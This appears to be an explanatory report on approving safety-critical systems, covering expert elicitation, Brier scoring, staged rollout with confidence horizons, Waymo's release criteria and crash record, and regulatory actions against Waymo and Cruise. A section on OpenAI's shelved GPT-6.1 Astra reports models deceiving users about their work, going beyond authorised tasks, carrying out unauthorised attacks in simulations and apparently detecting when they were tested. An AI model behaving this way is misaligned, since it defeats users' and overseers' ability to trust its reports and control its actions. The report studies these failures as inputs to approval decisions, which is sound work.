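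A single figure doesn't show how unsure a person is, so under the protocol each person gives four: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Suppose a radiologist's best guess for a tool's sensitivity is 70%, with a range of 60% to 80%, and the radiologist is 50% confident in that range. To make people's ranges comparable, the organiser converts them all to the same confidence level, often 80%. The simplest way is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/50, or 1.6, which gives the radiologist a range of 54% to 86%. The radiologist can change these figures if they look wrong.

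### Whether structured elicitation improves accuracy

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef that later measurements would answer. Seventy-six people made first estimates, and 58 of them, in eight groups, stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed any of their best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall. One participant had estimated the density of a harmful starfish at 60 per survey tow, noticed the mistake during the discussion, and changed it to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

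The groups' combined ranges were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, but did so 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. With only 13 questions, that improvement amounts to about one more correct range per group. There was no comparison group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the gain may have come simply from thinking again.

Participants' years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict their accuracy, so a hospital has little reason to rely on its most senior radiologist's estimate alone. Groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 participants combined, so a small group is enough.

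Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known or later-known answers. The simplest method compared for combining the experts' judgements, averaging their middle estimates, had a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges of uncertainty and taking the middle of the result. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined ranges was close to the true figure of 200.

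Averaging the ends of the ranges is also risky. If one expert expects a value between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Cooke and colleagues call this averaging a severe mistake, but Hemming and colleagues combined their groups' ranges this way.

Cooke's method, the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows. The simple average's error was 1.65 times as large as the weighted estimate's. When Cooke and colleagues tested the panels on questions they had not used to set the weights, the weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Most of that advantage came from narrower ranges, which were slightly less well calibrated. The evidence for asking experts about their uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence for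 any particular way of weighting them, particularly since Cooke was assessing his own method.

These methods take time. For one model of ransomware risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months. An approver can save effort by asking only about the claims the decision depends on.

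Informal surveys are quicker but can be much less useful. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The model had already done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

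### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if the claims they call 90% likely prove true about 90% of the time. To check this, someone has to record the probabilities and later find out which claims were true.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns such a record into one number. Let p be the probability a reviewer gives to a claim, and let x be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The score for that claim is:

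(p − x)²

The reviewer's overall score is the average over all claims. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a reviewer gives each of ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and seven are true. Each true claim scores 0.01 and each false one 0.81, so the average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.25. If the reviewer had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would also have scored 0.25, so overconfidence cancelled any advantage the reviewer's knowledge gave them.

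A reviewer cannot expect to improve this score by exaggerating. If a reviewer really believes a claim has probability q but reports p, the score they should expect is:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first part is smallest when p equals q, and the second does not depend on the report. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Calibration doesn't measure whether a reviewer can tell true claims from false ones. If seven of ten claims are true, a reviewer who gives each one 70% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the approver which three to worry about. A reviewer who gives 95% to the seven true claims and 20% to the three false ones would have a Brier score of about 0.014, compared with 0.21 for the first reviewer (lower is better).

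Ten claims are too few to judge a reviewer. Even if each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, three or more of the ten will be false about 7% of the time. This can happen more often if the claims can fail for the same reason. For example, three claims about a clot-detection tool might all fail because one batch of scans was mislabeled, and a reviewer who made one mistake would look as if they had made three.

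Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studied the same problem in the test questions that Cooke's method uses. In simulations with related questions, the usual calibration test wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions were only as informative as 11 to 13 independent ones. An organiser scoring approvers should therefore draw questions from several systems and hospitals.

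### Why rare mishaps are hard to score

The probabilities that matter most to an approver are often the hardest to check. Suppose one approver gives a system a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mishap in its first year and another gives it 1 in 100,000. If no mishap occurs, both have Brier scores of almost 0. If one does occur, their scores are 0.998 and 0.99998, nearly the same even though the second approver thought a mishap a hundred times less likely.

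A score based on the logarithm of the probability would clearly separate the two approvers, but only after a mishap. Without a mishap, it would take about 3,000 similar approvals, more than any approver makes, to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one was below 1 in 1,000. Approvers also rarely find out whether a system they refused would have been safe, so their records mostly cover the systems they approved.

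An approver who always predicts "no mishap" can look skilled when mishaps are unlikely. A similar problem arose in a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) answered questions about threats such as pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the first 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

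Predictions are more useful to score when their probabilities are less extreme and someone can check them soon. A hospital could ask for such predictions before it starts using a tool for blood clots.

| Prediction to record | When the hospital can check it |
|---|---|
| The chance that the tool finds at least 75% of clots in a local test | Before approval |
| The chance that the tool analyses at least 99% of eligible scans | After one month |
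| An 80% range for the share of alerts that are false | After three months |
| The chance that the next software update makes the tool miss a clot it used to find | At the update |

The best predictions test an assumption behind the claim about mishaps. For example, if the safety case relies on radiologists still reading every scan carefully, the approver could predict the results of an audit of their work.

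Skill at these predictions may not carry over to predicting rare mishaps. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term catastrophic risks, so it could not be used to judge whose views on those risks deserved more trust. An approver's good record on local tests is a reason to trust their next estimate of sensitivity, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk.

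### A set of measures for approvers

The following set of four measures is a synthesis of the methods above and the approval threshold. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What to measure | How | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to approve | Before seeing the evidence, the approver says whether they would approve if the chance that the system was unsafe were 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% | Name a strict limit, then understate the risk of a favoured system |
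| Felt confidence | Private probabilities and ranges for the main claims, before and after discussion | Work backwards from the decision they want, or give ranges too wide to be wrong |
| Understanding | Explanations without AI help, planted errors, hidden changes and the register of gaps | Rehearse the answers, or mark awkward gaps as unimportant |
| Accuracy | Brier scores for predictions the hospital can soon check | Choose predictions that are almost certain to come true |

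Measuring an approver's estimate of the risk separately from the risk they would accept helps to explain their decision. Suppose two approvers refuse the same tool. One thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe and would accept 5%. The other puts the chance at 2% but would accept only 1%. A good test result might soon change the first approver's mind, but the hospital should ask the second why their limit is so low. One possible reason is aversion to unknown probabilities.

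Suppose a third approver is 98% confident that the tool is safe but finds none of three planted errors. That confidence is poor evidence about the tool, and someone else should examine the claims that contained the errors.

Ranges are easy to game if the hospital checks only how often they contain the truth. Someone could give very wide ranges for eight questions out of ten and ranges that could not contain the truth for the other two, and appear calibrated at 80%. Hemming and colleagues therefore also scored the width of the ranges and the accuracy of the best guesses. They thought this made cheating very difficult, but they had not checked whether their scores were proper scoring rules.

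The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but an approver can still score well by choosing easy questions. One who gives 99% to ten near-certain claims will score 0.0001 if all are true. Someone else should therefore choose the questions, and the hospital should compare the approver's score with that of a simple rule, such as predicting that next month's figures will match last month's. An outsider can also write new tests of understanding for each decision, since an approver who has seen the planted errors before can find them from memory.

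The approver's risk limit is harder to protect, because an approver can state one limit in a questionnaire and apply another under pressure. The hospital can compare the stated limit with the approver's past decisions and have someone else estimate the chance that the system is unsafe.

Approvers are more tempted to game any of these measures if their pay or promotion depends on them. They might avoid difficult systems, or leave gaps off the register because admitting ignorance looks bad. A hospital can reduce that temptation by using the results mainly to decide which judgements need a second opinion.

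## Choosing between refusal, limited use and staged approval

An approver usually has options besides full approval and refusal. A hospital, for example, can put off the decision, restrict where or how much its staff use a tool, have somebody check every output, or start small and expand. These options deal with different kinds of doubt, so the approver needs to know which kind is holding up the decision.

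### What each option does about the doubt

| Option | Doubt it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None, though it prevents the harm | Nobody learns whether the system was safe |
| Delay for evidence | A specific gap that a test can fill, such as how many clots the tool finds on local scans | How people will behave once they rely on the tool |
| Narrow the operating domain | Whether the system works in conditions the tests left out | Whether the system stays within the limits |
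| Cap the scale | None, though it limits the total harm if the safety claim is false | The risk of each use |
| Add supervision | Whether a single error will lead to harm | Whether the supervisor will notice the error |
| Approve in stages | How often the system fails in real use | Very rare failures, and conditions the early stages did not include |

The Dublin hospital could have run its clot-finding tool for a few months with the alerts hidden. That would probably have revealed that the tool was not analysing a fifth of the scans, before any alert influenced a patient's care. But the hospital had to let radiologists use the tool to find out whether they read scans differently when they knew it was checking too.

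Supervision helps only if the supervisor makes different mistakes from the system. For example, a radiologist who misses every clot that a clot-detection tool misses will not reduce the number of missed clots.

A cap on scale is easy to overrate, because it shrinks an expected loss without turning it into a gain. In the earlier example of the approval threshold, full approval of a system with an 8% chance of being unsafe was worth −3.4. A trial at 2% of full scale divides both the benefit and the loss by 50, so the threshold stays at 4.8% and the trial by itself is worth −0.07.

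The information the trial provides can justify it. Suppose the trial is as informative as the test in that example, which was worth 2.54. If the approver allows the other 98% of use only after a pass, that later use is worth 0.98 × 2.54, or 2.49. Subtracting the 0.07 leaves 2.42. The test in the example exposed nobody, so if an equally informative test is possible without involving the public, the approver should choose it over the trial.

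Limiting a system's use does not make every possible loss smaller. A thief who steals a model's weights can do as much damage whether the developer had a hundred customers or a hundred million, and one shocking crash by a small fleet of self-driving vehicles could set back the whole industry.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not do well enough at staying within what users had authorised or at reporting its work to them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes these failings as high levels of deception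 and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Persistence is useful in an AI agent, but it becomes a problem when the agent meets a restriction it should respect.

Earlier that month OpenAI had made a different choice about the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it released with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

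One possible reason for the difference is that safeguards can block dangerous requests to a capable model but help less if the model's reports on its own work are misleading. A user who supervises an agent often relies on those reports. When they are in doubt, the approver has to find a check that does not use them, or refuse approval.

The refusal was closer to a delay than a final rejection. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the failings. Users also still faced some risk, because they still had GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in real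 use could differ.

Refusing to release a model also does not prevent harm during its development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, each with its own safeguards. Researchers first keep a model in an isolated environment, then staff use it under close monitoring, and finally the public gets access. By September, OpenAI had already disclosed that some of its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. It had paused training of its most advanced models a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. IANS notes that the reports do not link the shelved model to those incidents.

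An approver may therefore need to decide whether to continue training such models, well before anyone asks about release. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved the model. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

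Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company loses money when it withholds its best model, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI remains careful, a rival that is behind may not be. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which METR and three other outside organisations examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. Outside assessors can make it harder to hide a problem, but they can only advise unless they have the power to block a release.

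As quoted in the press, Jain named the failings but gave no scores or pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have released it with slightly better scores.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also approves its own releases, but it has published much more about how it decides. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists twelve acceptance criteria for reviewing a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company conducts this review before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

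The criteria cover the vehicle and its computers, how it drives, and how the service is run, including remote assistance and maintenance. Six of the criteria cover only driving.

| Part of the system | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
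| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| | Rules of the road | Performance on tests of traffic rules, and the rate of violations |
| | Vulnerable road users | All the results that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, including how often new ones turn up |
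| Vehicle | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what damage could follow |
| Vehicle and driving | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each known bug |
| All three | System safety | Hazards and their causes, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements, and the risk from any it does not |
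| | Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| | Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, and whether Waymo should suspend all or part of it |

For collision avoidance, the reference driver can be a computer model of an unimpaired person who is watching the road. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo sets different pass marks for different groups of scenarios.

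The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulations of what could have happened in near misses. This gives Waymo far more data than waiting for serious crashes would, but the approver then has to trust the simulations as well as the count of real collisions. Favarò and colleagues therefore include in their assessment confidence in the comparison with human drivers, along with whether the new release does worse than earlier ones.

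The criterion on impeded progress matters because a car that stops whenever it is unsure could have a good collision record while blocking an ambulance or sitting still in a fast lane. The high-severity criterion helps engineers decide when to stop looking for reasons for doubt. If they are still finding new dangerous situations at a steady rate, there are probably many more to find. A falling rate is more reassuring, unless they have stopped looking in the right places.

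Some of the criteria test whether people have finished their work, not how well the car drives. A release could meet them if engineers completed every planned analysis, even if the plan left out a hazard.

Waymo's release decision passes through three levels of responsibility. Each method of assessment has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior managers and technical leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which is accountable for the result, approves the targets and later decides on the release. Waymo sets new targets or reconfirms the old ones before each round of evaluation.

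The Safety Board also decides how the release will spread. Favarò and colleagues describe four controls.

- **Operating domain.** The board can leave out a condition, such as denser fog, if it is less confident about how the car will perform there.
- **Speed of rollout.** The new software reaches the fleet gradually in each area, while staff check whether it performs as the review predicted.
- **Total mileage.** A maximum for the fleet limits how many collisions a given collision rate can cause.
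- **Mileage in each city.** Two cities may both have rain within the approved range, but one may have much more of it, or less predictable weather. The board can allow fewer miles there.

These controls let the board be more precise than simply approving the system. If it is confident about driving in one city but unsure about another, it can allow most of the miles in the first city and a few in the second to learn from them.

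Outsiders can check only part of this process. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, although other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. They want industry and regulators to agree on measures first and minimum values afterwards. Without the targets, readers can see that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, but not how much better the cars have to be or how confident Waymo must be that they are.

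Waymo also combines the twelve results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that such different risks cannot yet be combined purely numerically, and the strange results that Graydon and Holloway got from confidence formulas support their caution. But the board could still let eleven good results outweigh a bad one, as a weighted average can. Failing one criterion does not formally block deployment. Single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past, so the board evidently can refuse, but the paper gives no details of those cases and no rule for future ones.

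Everyone in the chain of approval works for Waymo. One team runs the assessments, a separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. This protects against people marking their own work, but not against their shared interest in the company's growth. Waymo's crash record provides a check on outcomes, but only after a release is on the road.

### How quickly a fleet can grow

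*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to calculate how large a mileage cap should be, which Favarò and colleagues do not explain. The method uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the confidence horizon, the amount of future use over which the approver can have the required confidence that no mishap will occur.

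Suppose an approver is 92% confident, before any use, that a vehicle's design has no fault that could cause a mishap. Vehicles of that design then operate for a period without a mishap. The approver wants to be 95% confident that the next period, five times as long, will also pass without one.

The method assumes the worst case for the other 8%. A very dangerous fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very mild one would probably not cause one in future. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, which here has a 69% chance of causing no mishap during the past use.

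1. The chance of a clean record so far was 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69, or 97.5%.
2. The past and future together are six times as long as the past. The faulty vehicles have a chance of 0.69⁶, or about 11%, of getting through all of it. The overall chance is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11, or 92.9%.
3. Given the clean record so far, the chance of a clean future is 92.9% divided by 97.5%, or just over 95%.

The horizon is therefore five times the past use. If a vehicle-month is one vehicle in use for one month, 20 vehicle-months without a mishap would support another 100. The multiple depends on the prior confidence, as these figures from Bishop and colleagues show for a required confidence of 95%.

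| Prior confidence of no dangerous fault | Future use supported, as a multiple of past use | Future time supported if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.32 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The last column is lower because a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month, total use grows with the square of time. Total use therefore reaches six times its current level when the fleet has run for √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has so far, so the time remaining is 1.45 times the time already passed. After one year without a mishap, the horizon is about another year and a half at any constant rate of production.

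A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. Bishop and colleagues imagine five self-driving vehicles that work for two years on a closed site, such as a mine. Their 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 will last about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months. The approver can use this calculation to choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to investigate problems.

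Hardly anyone could be 92% confident that cars on public roads have no dangerous fault, so Bishop and colleagues give an example with a weaker belief. The approver is 80% confident that the cars will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no mishap in the next stage. (One sentence in the paper gives the chance of a mishap as "at most 90%", but it should be 10%.) Over a short trial, an accident rate that low is almost equivalent to zero, and past use supports a next stage about three times as long.

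| Month | Cars in use | Total vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

One car's first month supports running three cars in the second month. The four vehicle-months recorded by then would support 12 cars for a third month, but the example uses nine. After three months, the record supports another 39 vehicle-months, or about 4.3 months if the fleet stays at nine cars.

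The approximation is good enough here. At 10,000 kilometres a month, the 39 vehicle-months come to 390,000 kilometres. Cars that average one accident per 100 million kilometres would have less than a 0.5% chance of an accident over that distance.

The first month is the weak point because there is no record to build on. In the worst case, the chance of a month without a mishap is only about 80%, which is the approver's prior confidence. That month therefore needs other precautions, such as a safety driver who can take over the controls.

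Growing the fleet slowly does not make a faulty design safe either. In the example with 92% prior confidence, the chance that a design fault will ever cause a mishap is at most 8%, however fast the fleet grows. Slow growth helps because fewer vehicles share the fault when the first mishap exposes it, so the operator has a better chance of stopping them before a second mishap.

### Conditions for trusting the horizon

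The result depends mostly on the prior confidence, and engineers have sometimes been badly wrong about new systems. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy it. They think 92% confidence could be reasonable for a vehicle on a closed site if a simple, well-tested safety monitor can stop it, but they do not claim this for cars on public roads.

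Like the zero-failure rule, the method requires the vehicles and their surroundings to stay the same, so frequent software updates are a problem. The approver can still count the earlier record if the developer shows that an update does not reduce safety.

Finally, the calculation works only while there are no mishaps. If the approver is 92% confident that the vehicle has no dangerous fault, a single mishap from such a fault proves that it has one, and that confidence drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues think a complete loss of confidence is a reasonable response early on. However, an acceptable car can still have an early accident. One that averages an accident every 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million.

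### Objections to learning from public use

Philip Koopman's objection to proving cars safe by driving them also applies to staged approval, because the public bears the risk of the trial. A cap reduces the number of people exposed but not the risk to each of them. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo does not intend to disadvantage any city when it divides its mileage between them, but people in the first city are still exposed to new software when the company knows least about it. An approver can require safety drivers in the first stage and a separate criterion for pedestrians. These measures lower the risk to people who never agreed to take part, but do not replace their consent.

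Companies also tend to start where driving is easy, which may be sensible but makes the early record less informative. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict performance in winter, and point out that one test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will operate. Suppose only one of the 13 vehicle-months in their example was in rain. If the approver applies the same rule to rain separately, the record supports three more vehicle-months of wet driving. If it rains a third of the time in autumn, nine cars will use up that allowance in one month instead of 4.3. A company that wants to expand into wetter places would first have to collect more wet driving, which is roughly what Waymo does when it limits mileage in a city with unfamiliar weather.

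The objection that worries me least on paper may matter most in practice, namely that people find it hard to stop.

A company that has hired staff, bought cars and promised investors a larger fleet has strong reasons to explain away a bad result. The trial at 2% of full scale was worth 2.42 only because the approver would refuse further use after a fail. Full use after a fail would be worth −5.82 in the same units. If the chance of going to full use despite a fail is more than about 42%, the trial is worth less than refusing at the start.

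OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, so companies can resist commercial pressure. But no customer depended on the model yet, and it is harder to withdraw one that thousands of businesses already use. An approver can make stopping easier by writing down, before each stage begins, which results would end the expansion. Permission can also expire when the confidence horizon does, so that the company has to justify continuing rather than the approver having to justify a halt.

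## Keeping or withdrawing approval as evidence arrives

Once a system is in use, its record starts to show whether the safety case was right. An approver can check this only if they wrote down at the start what record they expected.

### What to write down at approval

Suppose a city approves a fleet of driverless taxis. The table lists some predictions the approver could take from the safety case, and what would follow if each proved wrong. The figures are invented.

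| What the safety case predicts | Restrict use if | End use if |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 injury crashes a quarter at the present mileage | There are 10 or more | There are 15 or more |
| About 50 near misses a quarter, such as emergency stops just short of a pedestrian | There are 65 or more | The rate stays high after a restriction |
| The cars never enter lanes closed for roadworks | A car enters one | Another does so after the company reports a fix |
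| The company reports every crash in full within five days | A report is late | The company has withheld or misstated an important fact |

UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles, calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. Each indicator tests a particular claim in the safety case and has a threshold that shows when the claim may be false.

If the first prediction is right, about 3% of quarters will still have ten or more injury crashes by chance. Over three years, a fleet that is as safe as predicted has a 32% chance of reaching that threshold at least once, which is a good reason to respond with a restriction rather than a ban. If the cars are twice as dangerous as predicted, the fleet has a 54% chance of reaching the threshold in the first quarter and a 96% chance of reaching it within a year.

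Near misses give a faster warning because there are more of them. If 50 are expected each quarter, a threshold of 65 causes a false alarm in about 2% of quarters, and a fleet with twice the predicted rate is almost certain to cross it in the first quarter. But near misses are useful only if they rise and fall with the danger. A company could reduce the number of emergency stops by making its cars brake less readily, which might cause more crashes.

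One incident is enough to show that an assumption in the safety case is false. If the case relies on the cars recognising closed lanes, a single car driving into one shows that the argument is wrong somewhere, even if nobody was there to be hurt.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same five areas: Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

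| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact, which they are not. For example, Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The other two comparisons are not corrected for unreported crashes, so they may understate Waymo's advantage.

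The law requires operators to report these crashes, and Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can check its calculations. Insurance claims also support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

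The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain.

The record does not show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo includes deaths in all three categories but gives no separate figure because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count it. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Those miles must also be driven with the same software, and Waymo's total combines many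 versions.

Waymo also keeps its targets for each release private, so outsiders cannot check the record against them. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to judge.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after some of its cars had driven into closed construction zones. A recall followed, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wrote in its recall notice that the cars could enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Waymo resumed freeway trips later in the year.

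On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", because the incidents had recurred after the restrictions and corrections made in May.

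No one was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything, but the DMV acted because an assumption had failed and a fix had not worked, much like the third row of the table above. It still let Waymo drive on other streets. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway trips in other states too, and recalled all 4,488 of its cars over problems with closed lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

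The ban may itself cause harm, because passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now go with a human driver, and nobody has enough freeway data to say which is more dangerous. The DMV could still reasonably act, because a car driving at speed among construction workers could kill several people, and the company's explanation of why this would not happen again had just proved wrong.

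An earlier fix is also in doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. It considered the update sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026.

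In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding against the company. The update may not have made the cars worse, even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo drove about a third of its total mileage to June 2026 in the first half of that year, so the number of incidents could rise while the rate per mile fell. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. But if the safety case predicted that the update would end the problem, even a few later incidents contradict that prediction.

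Waymo has sometimes narrowed its cars' operating domain while it worked on a repair. By 20 April 2026, it had tightened its weather limits in response to a fault that could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Other problems are harder to address with such limits. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating. A crash count includes this as one injury but does not record whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

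### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown DMV officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video.

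Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble. They had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 people at the company knew of it. The firm found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof of a plan to deceive them. In December 2023, *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles* (Hawkins, 2023) described a possible fine of $1.5 million over the video. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false crash report and agreed to pay $500,000.

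According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its permit to deploy and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

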